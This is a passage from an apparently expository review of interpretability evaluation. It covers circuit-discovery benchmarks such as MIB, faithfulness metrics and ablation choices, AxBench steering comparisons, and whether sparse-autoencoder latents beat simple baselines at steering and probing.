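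The headline accuracy averages the two kinds of pairs. Copying the whole answer would pass nearly all the pairs that differ only in the carry and almost none of the random ones, for a score of about 50%. DAS reached 65% in its best layer, which is only about 15 points higher. Llama may not use a carry, or it may store one in a form that no set of directions can isolate. The benchmark can't distinguish these possibilities because it assumes that the proposed variable exists, as the team acknowledges.

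For IOI, the track goes back to the four heads in GPT-2 that turn attention away from the repeated name. They send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about its position in the sentence. The causal model predicts the logit difference as

$$0.05 + 2.01\,P + 0.77\,T,$$

where $P$ (position) and $T$ (the name itself) are each 1 normally and −1 if the intervention reverses that signal. The score is the average squared error of this prediction, so lower is better. DAS got 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for assigning whole heads to each signal. The team takes this as evidence that the signals can be separated. A squared error of 2.08 corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.4 logits, however, and reversing the name signal is only supposed to move the result by 1.5. Some of the error is probably ordinary variation between sentences, which no method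 could remove, but the case for the name signal is weak.

### Do the results show progress?

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the benchmark clearly separates good methods from bad ones, and that this increases their confidence in "real progress in the field". The first claim holds up, at least for large differences, since a gap as wide as a CMD of 0.03 against 0.75 isn't luck. The second needs more evidence, because methods can differ widely without the newer ones being better.

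EAP-IG-inputs, an integrated-gradients version of attribution patching, was meant to fix the original method, so comparing the two directly tests whether it did. The improvement on CPR is convincing, as EAP-IG-inputs beat plain attribution patching in all 11 combinations of model and task on the public test sets and in nine of them on the private ones. The public CMD scores are weaker evidence, since EAP-IG-inputs won in four combinations, tied in four and lost in three, and the scores differed by more than 0.05 only on IOI in Qwen.

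The gains from integrated gradients were also larger on the familiar tasks, IOI and arithmetic, where it multiplied CPR by between 1.5 and 6. On the colour questions and ARC, it raised CPR by only 5–42%, and the older method had the lower CMD in three of six cases, with two ties. This is roughly what one would expect if researchers had spent years refining their methods on IOI, the danger that led Mueller and colleagues to add new tasks. The newer tasks may just be harder, and the small differences could easily reverse, because each test set has only 50 colour questions and the results have no error bars. Still, the results offer little support for the idea that better scores on IOI carry over to the newer tasks.

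In the causal variable track, newer methods were not reliably better. Learned masks over plain dimensions did better than masks over SAE latents, although learned masks are older than SAEs for language models. This could count as progress in knowledge, though not in tools, because the field now has evidence against a popular assumption.

The strongest evidence of progress is that finding circuits now takes less computation and human effort. Exact edge patching and mask learning were impractical on Gemma and Llama, but attribution methods found circuits in both that reproduce the model's preference on IOI almost perfectly. A few years earlier, a team needed a long, careful study to map one circuit in GPT-2 small. However, the newer methods return a list of edges without explaining what the components do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*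 (2026) makes this point about MIB and uses InterpBench models to test explanations of the components as well.

MIB has at least made new claims easier to check. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaced the slope calculation in MIB's two best attribution methods with an alternative called RelP and compared the results under the same rules. It is less certain that a better score in such a comparison means a better circuit, because the methods ranked so differently when they were tested against the known circuit in the InterpBench model.

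## Does a higher faithfulness score mean a better circuit?

MIB ranks methods mainly by the faithfulness of their circuits, yet the method with the best overall scores did only moderately well at finding the right edges in the one network with a known circuit. Miller and colleagues had already found in 2024 that apparently minor choices about ablation can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score, so the score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that changing the ablation method can even reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

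One of these choices is whether to ablate whole components or single connections. The IOI circuit, for example, consists of attention heads and particular connections between them. A node-level test keeps all the outgoing connections of every head in the circuit, while an edge-level test keeps only the connections that are part of the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two tests on circuits that copy a token from earlier in the text, in five models from the open Pythia family. A circuit's accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher on the node-level test than on the edge-level test.

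Node-level tests give such high faithfulness scores because they add unlisted edges to the circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from InterpBench, where a circuit with 30 listed edges grows to 587 if every component keeps all its outgoing connections. MIB avoids this problem by counting all those edges towards the circuit's size.

Also in 2024, Shi and colleagues proposed statistical tests of three properties. A circuit should do the task as well as the whole model (preservation), the model should be unable to do the task without the circuit (localisation), and the circuit should have no unnecessary parts (minimality). According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are sufficient and necessary for the task, and the IOI circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs.

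A benchmark needs a faithfulness score to pick the better of two circuits, and an imperfect score could still be good enough for that. Geng and colleagues published a direct test of this in October 2026.

### Choosing between two circuits of the same size

The test requires one score to choose by and another to check the choice. The first is faithfulness, here measured by how closely the circuit's probabilities for the possible outputs match the model's:

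$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{KL}(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the intact model's distribution $p_M$ and the circuit's distribution $p_S$ are identical, and positive otherwise, so the best possible $F$ is 0. The team computes $F$ on 100 validation prompts.

The second score, $Q$, is the percentage of answers on 100 other prompts for which the circuit agrees with the intact model, including the model's mistakes. If circuit B has the higher $Q$ and circuit W has the higher $F$, the pair counts as a *misranking*:

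$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B).$$

Both circuits are always the same size, so W can't be worse merely because it is smaller. For $Q$, the team always replaces the activations outside the circuit with values from other prompts, which it calls resampling. For $F$, it compares resampling with using average values and using zeros.

Four of the tasks have published circuits: IOI, completing acronyms, completing Python documentation (Docstring), and Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small must complete a year so that it is later than one mentioned earlier. On Greater-Than, $Q$ counts correct completions instead of agreement with the model. Ten more tasks come from InterpBench, where the circuits are known.

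In the first experiment, which involves no discovery method, Geng and colleagues took each published or known circuit, removed some of its parts at random and added the same number from outside. They swapped anywhere from a single part to 75% of the circuit. Under resampling, faithfulness misranked 4.4–7.8% of the pairs of altered circuits on the four language-model tasks. On Greater-Than, the rate rose from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4% with zeros, which is no better than chance. The circuits that wrongly scored higher with zeros had a $Q$ about 26 points lower, on average, than the circuits they were ranked above.

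Mean ablation can be a worse choice than zero ablation. When the team compared the published IOI circuit with 30 versions that had 5% of their edges swapped, the worse circuit got the higher faithfulness score in 2 cases with resample ablation, 4 with zero ablation and 25 with mean ablation.

The second experiment used circuits from four discovery methods. Two were attribution patching (EAP) and its integrated-gradients version (EAP-IG). ACDC deletes edges one at a time if the output barely changes, and Edge-SP learns a mask over the edges. Each method ran 30 times per task. These are the shares of misranked pairs on the four language-model tasks, where both circuits in a pair come from the same method:

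| Method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros | Average loss in Q under resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

The last column gives the average over misranked pairs only. On the InterpBench tasks, the rates under resampling were lower for three of the methods, at 2.5–8.4%. The rate for Edge-SP was 16.2%.

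### How serious are the errors?

A score unrelated to $Q$ would misrank half of the pairs that don't tie. On the four language-model tasks, about 15% of pairs tie on $Q$, so guessing would misrank roughly 42% of all pairs. Under resampling, faithfulness misranks 18% for all four methods together, so it is informative. With zeros, it misranks 41%, which makes it practically worthless for choosing between circuits from the same method.

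Most of the misrankings under resampling are also small. The median loss is 0.67 points, which on most tasks is two answers out of 300, since the team runs each of the 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement values. A lead of two answers could easily disappear with another 100 prompts, so some of these misrankings may not be real. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference in $Q$ for this experiment. Only 36 of the 5,316 pairs, or 0.7%, were misranked with a loss of five points or more, compared with 9.5% when the team replaced values with zeros. The range of 13.2–24.4% therefore overstates how often someone using resampling would end up with a noticeably worse circuit.

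### Is the second score a fair judge?

$Q$ also depends on an ablation, because running a circuit requires replacing the rest of the network with something. When $F$ uses zeros and $Q$ uses resampling, a misranking shows that the two ablations rank circuits differently, but not which ranking is right.

Geng and colleagues answer that misrankings also occur when both scores use resampling, so different ablations can't be the whole explanation. They also argue that $Q$ behaves as a measure of quality should. The published IOI circuit gets 99%, the known InterpBench circuits get 97–100%, and average scores generally fall as more of a circuit's edges are replaced, down to 48% for IOI with three quarters replaced. However, the published Docstring circuit gets only 34%, and three of the four discovery methods score higher on average, so either that circuit is poor or $Q$ doesn't measure its quality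 well.

InterpBench provides better evidence against using zeros, because its correct circuits don't depend on $Q$. On one task, it tested 30 altered circuits, each made by swapping 75% of the correct circuit's edges for random ones. The altered circuits agreed with the model on about 11% of answers, compared with 99.9% for the correct circuit. Yet all 30 were rated more faithful than the correct circuit with zeros, while none were with resampling. This may partly be because InterpBench's training procedure makes the correct circuits withstand resampling but not zeros. Still, anyone who had used zeros to look for the circuit would have been badly misled.

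A separate problem is that $F$ compares whole distributions while $Q$ counts matching answers. In an invented example, the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The first has a KL divergence of only 0.0008, but its top answer differs from the model's. The second has a divergence of 1.57, but its top answer matches. The first circuit is therefore better by $F$ and the second by $Q$. Most people would probably prefer the first, since it reproduces the model's nearly even split almost exactly.

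Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores needn't agree and say they are asking whether the disagreement leads to substantial losses in practice. They also repeated the comparison with two scores based on the margin between right and wrong answers, one in logits and one in probabilities. Under resampling, these misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of the pairs on the language-model tasks, about the same as KL divergence, so the problem isn't peculiar to KL divergence. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a larger margin always improves both margin scores, whereas on three of the four tasks $Q$ rewards a circuit for repeating the model's mistakes. Nobody has yet shown how many of the misrankings would remain with a second score that also compares whole distributions.

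### Restoring the missing signals

Geng and colleagues blame what they call *context distortion*. Ablation replaces the signals that a circuit's components receive from outside the circuit, so the components compute with inputs they wouldn't receive in the intact model. A circuit can therefore score well because it happens to work with those inputs.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the discovery experiment. In each pair, the better circuit scored at least 0.5 points higher on $Q$, but the other scored higher on faithfulness on both the validation and the test prompts. They then restored some of the missing signals to their values in the intact model on the same prompt, without changing the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that, when restored, made the better circuit score higher on faithfulness on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore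 signals to about 5% of the eligible components, typically a single component with 17 incoming connections.

The result is less conclusive than it sounds because the team tried up to 50 random sets of signals for each pair, ten at each of five sizes, and ran no matched controls. They could have run the same search on pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly. If the search reversed most of those rankings too, the 96 reversals would show only that the order of two similar circuits is easy to change.

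The procedure can also help the better circuit for reasons unrelated to distortion. Suppose W scores higher because it contains a useful connection that B lacks. Restoring the signal on that connection supplies it to B but changes nothing in W, so W loses its advantage. Geng and colleagues concede that restored signals may supply information that a circuit wouldn't compute on its own, and they present the method as a diagnostic, not a new score. The experiment shows that rankings depend on signals from outside the circuit, but it doesn't show that distortion causes 96% of misrankings.

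### Prompts on which the score breaks down

MIB's faithfulness formula divides the circuit's effect by the whole model's, which can be close to zero on a single prompt. If replacing the contrasting prompt with the original one changes the model's preference by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, faithfulness is 21, when the ideal is 1. On another prompt, the changes are 0.80 and 0.60, so faithfulness is 0.75, although the circuit is off by 0.20 in both cases.

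*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports such extremes in GPT-2 small on a task that requires matching a verb to a singular or plural subject. On one prompt, the distance from the ideal score was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges but about 80 for a larger one. The worst scores mostly came from prompts on which the model barely responded. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be larger on prompts on which the model responded strongly. Wu and colleagues conclude that the variation between prompts is largely benign.

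They also suggest why circuits do relatively badly on weak prompts. When the model's response is weaker, the most important edges contribute much less while minor edges contribute about as much as before, so the edges left out of the circuit account for a larger share of the total. The evidence is correlations in two small models, but these held across three tasks and many circuit sizes. MIB largely avoids the problem by averaging over prompts before dividing, although an average can also hide prompts on which a circuit really fails.

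Averaging isn't possible for a researcher who wants to explain a single answer. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, looked for such explanations on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Here are three examples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where performance is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the wrong ones:

| | Model, original question | Model, contrasting question | Circuit | Usual score | Bounded score |
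|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| Question 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| Question 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

In the second example, the model did better on the contrasting question, which is meant to remove the information it needs, so the divisor is negative. The bounded score in the last column is the replacement that Wu and Barez propose, normalised deviation faithfulness:

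$$\mathrm{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L_{model} - L_{circuit}}{L_{model} - L_{contrast}}\right|,\ 1\right).$$

$L$ stands for the performances in the table. The score is 1 for a perfect match and penalizes a circuit equally for doing better or worse than the model. It can't fall below 0, which keeps a single strange question from dominating an average. But it still divides by the same small number. The circuits for questions 1 and 3 both score 0, although the first is off by 0.14 and the second by 1.09.

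### Circuits that fail on variants of their own task

A circuit can also score well on the prompts used to test it and badly on others that a person would consider the same task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this with 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI sentences with three people instead of two, or in the passive voice. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant, then tested it on related variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse on the new variant than that variant's own circuit by more than measurement noise.

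Across three models, both circuits transferred in 43 of 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. One task lists boxes with their contents and asks what is in a particular box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The one-way transfers are hard to interpret because one circuit may contain the other. The 7 pairs in which neither transferred are better evidence of different mechanisms, but they are a small minority.

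Rai and colleagues also showed that high faithfulness doesn't guarantee a single mechanism. In Llama-3.1 8B, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. They ran EAP-IG on an equal mixture of both tasks and got one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, no worse than the separate circuits. Of its edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher who didn't know about the mixture would have had no reason to suspect that the circuit combined two separate ones.

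Wu and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates for matching verbs to subjects fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. Because a task can be phrased in endless ways, they argue that a complete circuit for it may be unattainable, and that steering a model through a circuit may fail on untested phrasings.

That argument relies heavily on overlap, and results from Bayat Makou and colleagues show why overlap is weak evidence. They extracted 75 circuits for the copying task from prompts with rare, common or mixed tokens. The circuits differed by token type, but edges found with only one type also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of a circuit's performance. Repeated runs on the same token type also gave different circuits that did the same job. To check its tests,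 the team trained small networks to use two separate mechanisms and was able to detect the difference.

Rai and colleagues also found that the typical overlap was nearly the same for pairs of circuits that transferred both ways (0.54) and pairs that transferred only one way (0.55), where 1 would mean identical circuits. Testing a circuit on new prompts is therefore more informative than comparing its edges with another circuit's. These tests support the claim that some tasks involve several mechanisms, but not the claim that every phrasing has its own.

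### Proposed remedies

One proposal makes the search itself more stable. Méloux and colleagues had reported in 2025 that EAP-IG finds substantially different circuits when it runs on a new sample of the same kind of prompts. Wu and colleagues trace part of this to how the method averages slopes. The slopes from its $K$ steps all get the same weight, although the activation may move a long way in one step and hardly at all in the next. Their alternative, CEAP, weights each slope by how far the activation $a$ actually moves:

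$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{k}\,(a_{k+1} - a_k),$$

where $m$ is the measure of performance. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and to 1 in the second, and the slopes are 3 and 0. EAP-IG uses the average slope and gets 1.5. CEAP gets 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7, which is closer to the real effect if most of the change happens in the first step. In experiments on four models, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG, and often more. The faithfulness of the two methods was similar, so a comparison by faithfulness alone would have missed the improvement.

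Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest running a discovery method several times and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. They also want researchers to test circuits at the edge level and to try each circuit on every condition in the comparison.

Rai and colleagues propose splitting the dataset instead. They calculate the importance of every edge separately for each prompt, group prompts with similar patterns, and then search for one circuit per group. The resulting circuits differed in which prompts they worked on, although the team treats the groups only as hypotheses about mechanisms. The method needs no labels for the variants, so it could reveal an unplanned mixture.

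Seth and colleagues propose reporting several measurements instead of one. CircuitKIT, their software library from the company Lexsi Labs, converts the results of 13 discovery methods into a common format, then runs six diagnostics on a circuit with a single command. It also supplies matched baselines and lets users prune or edit a model based on a circuit, then test the altered model on ordinary benchmarks. The company uses six diagnostics because of Miller and colleagues' finding about ablation. By the company's count, MIB covers two of the six.

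CircuitKIT reports that EAP-IG circuits are highly stable when the data change, which seems to contradict Méloux and colleagues. The results may differ because CircuitKIT describes circuits as sets of components or neurons, and two circuits can use the same components but connect them differently.

Having six numbers also doesn't help much if they are all wrong in the same cases. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits on the language-model tasks, all three scores that Geng and colleagues calculated ranked the worse circuit higher, and in 144 of those it was worse by at least five points. The three scores came from the same runs with the same replacement values, so a set of diagnostics is more likely to catch such errors if the ablation and the prompts are also varied.

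## Do interpretability tools beat simpler methods at steering and classification?

Faithfulness scores are hard to check because nobody knows the correct circuit. *Downstream tasks*, practical jobs such as steering a model or classifying text, avoid this problem. Anyone can see whether a model has started writing about dinosaurs or whether a classifier has caught a harmful request, without knowing which features the model uses. These tasks also allow a comparison with simpler methods that don't explain how the model works. A user can steer a model by prompting it or by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples. An ordinary probe on the raw activations may be enough to classify text. A tool that has found the concepts a model works with should match or beat these methods.

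### How AxBench works

Before 2025, steering methods had no common test. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced one that measures how well methods detect a concept in a text and get a model to write about it. It used two layers from each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

The 500 concepts come from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept has an SAE latent that supposedly represents it. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training texts and about 72 test texts, some with the concept and some without. The texts without it include hard negatives, which are easy to mistake for texts that contain the concept.

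In the detection test, each method scores every token, and the code combines the token scores into one score per text. The result is the AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it.

In the steering test, the model answers ten ordinary user requests per concept while the code steers it. A judge model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

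$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which counts as 0 if any of the three grades is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later used the same grading and published some of the answers. In one, they amplified a "dinosaur" latent and asked for names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school. The model suggested "Dino Academy" and "Jurassic Jigs", which earned 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. In another, they amplified a "China" latent and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama. The model described Beijing. That answer got 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0. An ordinary average would have given it 1.

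The score also depends on steering strength. In *AxBench*, stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions, while weak steering may leave the concept out. *AxBench* therefore tests 14 strengths for each method and concept, picks the one with the best overall score on five of the requests, and reports its score on the other five. Because the choice relies on only five requests, it will sometimes be a poor one. This puts steering at a slight disadvantage to prompting and fine-tuning, which have no strength to choose.

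### What beat what

Most of the methods in AxBench steer by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations, and they differ in where the direction comes from:

- **Difference in means:** The direction is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.
- **Linear probe:** The direction is the weights of an ordinary probe.
- **PCA and LAT:** The direction is the one along which the activations vary most (PCA) or along which the differences between random pairs of activations vary most (LAT).
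- **Supervised steering vector:** Training finds a vector that makes texts with the concept more likely when the code adds it.
- **SAE:** The direction is that of the latent whose Neuronpedia description supplied the concept.
- **SAE, chosen with labels:** The direction is that of the latent that best separates the training texts.
- **ReFT-r1:** Training finds one direction for both jobs.

The team invented ReFT-r1, which uses a direction $w$ to detect a concept in an activation $h$ by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(h \cdot w)$. During training, it also adds $w$ to every activation in the text, scaled by the average of the $k$ highest detection scores. Training adjusts $w$ to make texts with the concept more likely and penalises detection scores outside the top $k$.

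Prompting means that a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, which the code puts in front of the request. The fine-tuning methods are full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and LoReFT, which trains edits to the activations. The results, with steering scores out of 2, are:

| Method | Steering average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Detection average |
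|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.695 |
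| SAE, chosen with labels | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.917 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.712 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.912 |

The full fine-tuning results cover only 20 of the concepts. Prompting has the best average, and its lead is much larger on the larger model, perhaps because that model follows instructions better. ReFT-r1 nearly matches prompting at layer 10 of the smaller model but scores far below it on the larger one.

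SAEs lose to difference in means, which takes one subtraction to compute. That loss is less one-sided than the averages suggest. Compared concept by concept, with ties counted as half a win, difference in means beat SAEs 58.7% of the time, ReFT-r1 81.8% and prompting 94.5%. (Those are the figures in the paper's table. Its text gives 61.6% for difference in means and 88.0% for ReFT-r1.)

The detection scores are weaker evidence of how well the methods find concepts inside the model. A classifier that only counts words, with no access to the model, scored 0.914, so the vocabulary of these artificial texts is enough to identify most of the concepts. The gap between the two SAE rows is more informative. The same SAEs improve from 0.695 to 0.917 when the training texts are used to choose the latent for each concept, so much of their poor detection comes from matching the wrong latent to a concept.

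Choosing a better detector didn't improve steering, though. The latent chosen with labelled data steers slightly worse than the original one, and the linear probe is among the best detectors but close to the bottom at steering. A direction can detect a concept without having much effect on what the model writes.

Wu and colleagues say that the SAEs did poorly partly because Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions tend to name particular words and miss more abstract concepts. If so, better descriptions or a better choice of latents should improve the results, and two later papers tried this.

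### Choosing latents by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that people were steering with the wrong latents. They distinguish latents that respond to something in the input from latents that affect the output. To tell them apart, they first multiply a latent's direction by the matrix that turns final activations into logits. This gives the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. They then amplify the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and look at whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, they compute

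$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p .$$

The *output score* is $P$ with the latent amplified minus $P$ without it. Computing it takes a single run of the model and no examples of the concept.

A latent at layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" has an output score of about 0.000005. When the team amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school school school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A latent for hair at layer 22 has an output score of 0.81, and with suitable steering the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Latents of the first kind are mostly in early layers, those of the second kind are mostly in late layers, and few latents are of both kinds.

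The team then reran AxBench's steering test on the larger model and dropped every latent with an output score below a threshold:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.630 | 0.401 |
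| LoRA, as Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. But at layer 31, most of the improvement appears before they filter anything. The unfiltered rerun scored 2.8 times as high as the original, and the filter added another 21%. They suggest that the rerun differs because it sampled different requests or because the judge model is unstable. Either could have changed the other methods' scores too, but they copied those scores from AxBench instead of rerunning the methods. The paper also says that SAEs reach 90.7% of the best comparable method's score at layer 20, but that figure matches a comparison with LoRA. SAEs reach 87% of ReFT-r1's higher score.

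A larger problem for the comparison is that the filter removes difficult concepts from the SAEs' average rather than finding better latents for them. The averages for ReFT-r1 and LoRA cover all 500 concepts, while the SAEs' average leaves out those they were likely to fail on. In another of the team's experiments, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the latents. A fair comparison would score every method on only the concepts that remain after filtering.

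The output score is still useful because it predicts, with fairly little compute, which latents will steer well. It is less useful to someone who wants a model to write about a specific topic when the only latent for that topic has a low score.

### Choosing latents with labelled posts

Jørgensen and Hansen add supervision from topic tags, such as "baseball", that users gave their posts on 11 forums of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For each pair of latent and tag, they measured how well the tag can be predicted from the share of a post's tokens that activate the latent, using an F1 score that corrects for how common the tag is. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best pairs for each forum.

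On several forums, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. According to the paper's subtitle, SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They did outperform difference in means, going by AxBench's figures, but prompting still did better.

Some of the evidence is better than in the earlier reply. The team also steered with 100 random latents, using their Neuronpedia descriptions, and got results close to AxBench's, so the new set-up didn't raise the scores by itself. Latents the method selected steered better than random ones even with their old descriptions. The team tuned the method on seven forums and one layer, and it also worked on the four forums and the layer they had held out. The output score made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement came from matching latents with tags.

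However, the LoRA and SAE scores are not directly comparable, because LoRA was tested on AxBench's 500 concepts and the SAEs only on the 50 topics per forum that they represented best. Prompting also scored clearly higher on the new topics than on AxBench's concepts, which Jørgensen and Hansen attribute to simpler labels. LoRA would probably score higher on the new topics too, but they didn't test it. They also used larger SAEs, different layers, and 20 requests per latent instead of ten to choose the steering strength and measure the result.

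They also write that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, but this appears to be a misunderstanding, since the AxBench paper describes choosing the strength separately for each concept. This supposed difference can't explain why the original SAE scores were so low.

Their method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well, so the positive result depends on Gemma and its SAEs. The judge may have scored the SAEs somewhat too low. When the team amplified a latent for "training", the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", and the judge gave it 0 for the concept, although hypertrophy is a common aim of weight training. In a small trial, Danish students graded some answers more generously than the judge, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method over another.

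Together, the replies show that some SAE latents steer far better than AxBench's averages suggest and that researchers can identify them in advance. Neither reply shows SAEs beating fine-tuning on the same concepts, and prompting still performs best in both. Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting is hard to match because the model's makers trained it to follow prompts, so some readers may consider the comparison unfair. That objection matters when judging how well SAEs represent concepts, but not when the goal is only to make the model write about a topic such as baseball.

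Steering has side effects that a short test can miss. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, from the research group EleutherAI, reports that amplifying latents linked to refusal made a model more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training) but worse at several ordinary benchmarks, even on harmless inputs. Adding more latents doesn't reliably fix weak steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared several methods of ranking latents and found that adding more of the top-ranked ones didn't steadily improve results with any method.

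### SAE probes against ordinary probes

An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so a classifier that uses them has no information that the activation lacks, and usually has less. Researchers still hoped that a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to learn accidental patterns, especially when the training data are poor.

Kantamneni and colleagues designed their study to give SAEs a chance to beat simpler methods. They worked mainly with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and its Gemma Scope SAEs. For each of their 113 datasets, they trained SAE probes on the 16 or 128 latents that differ most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods on the raw activations: logistic regression (the ordinary linear probe), logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

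They wanted to know what SAEs add for somebody who already has the standard methods. They therefore picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test AUROC, first choosing from only the standard methods and then including SAE probes. This avoids the common mistake of picking a method by its test score. With enough SAEs, one of them will have the best test score on some datasets by luck, but nobody could have known in advance to use it.

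| Setting | What the team varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful, balanced data | Nothing | Slightly worse, chosen on 14 of 113 datasets |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Changed test data | Eight datasets, with changes such as translation | Often worse than logistic regression |

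In the last two settings, validation data can't show which method will do best on the test data, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. These results are averages, and SAE probes did better on some individual datasets. In the harder settings, SAE probes had higher validation scores on up to 40 datasets, but choosing them on that basis did not improve average test performance.

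An interpretable latent need not generalise. In one test, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the team translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent isn't active on the French phrase at all. The latent's description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't indicate this limitation.

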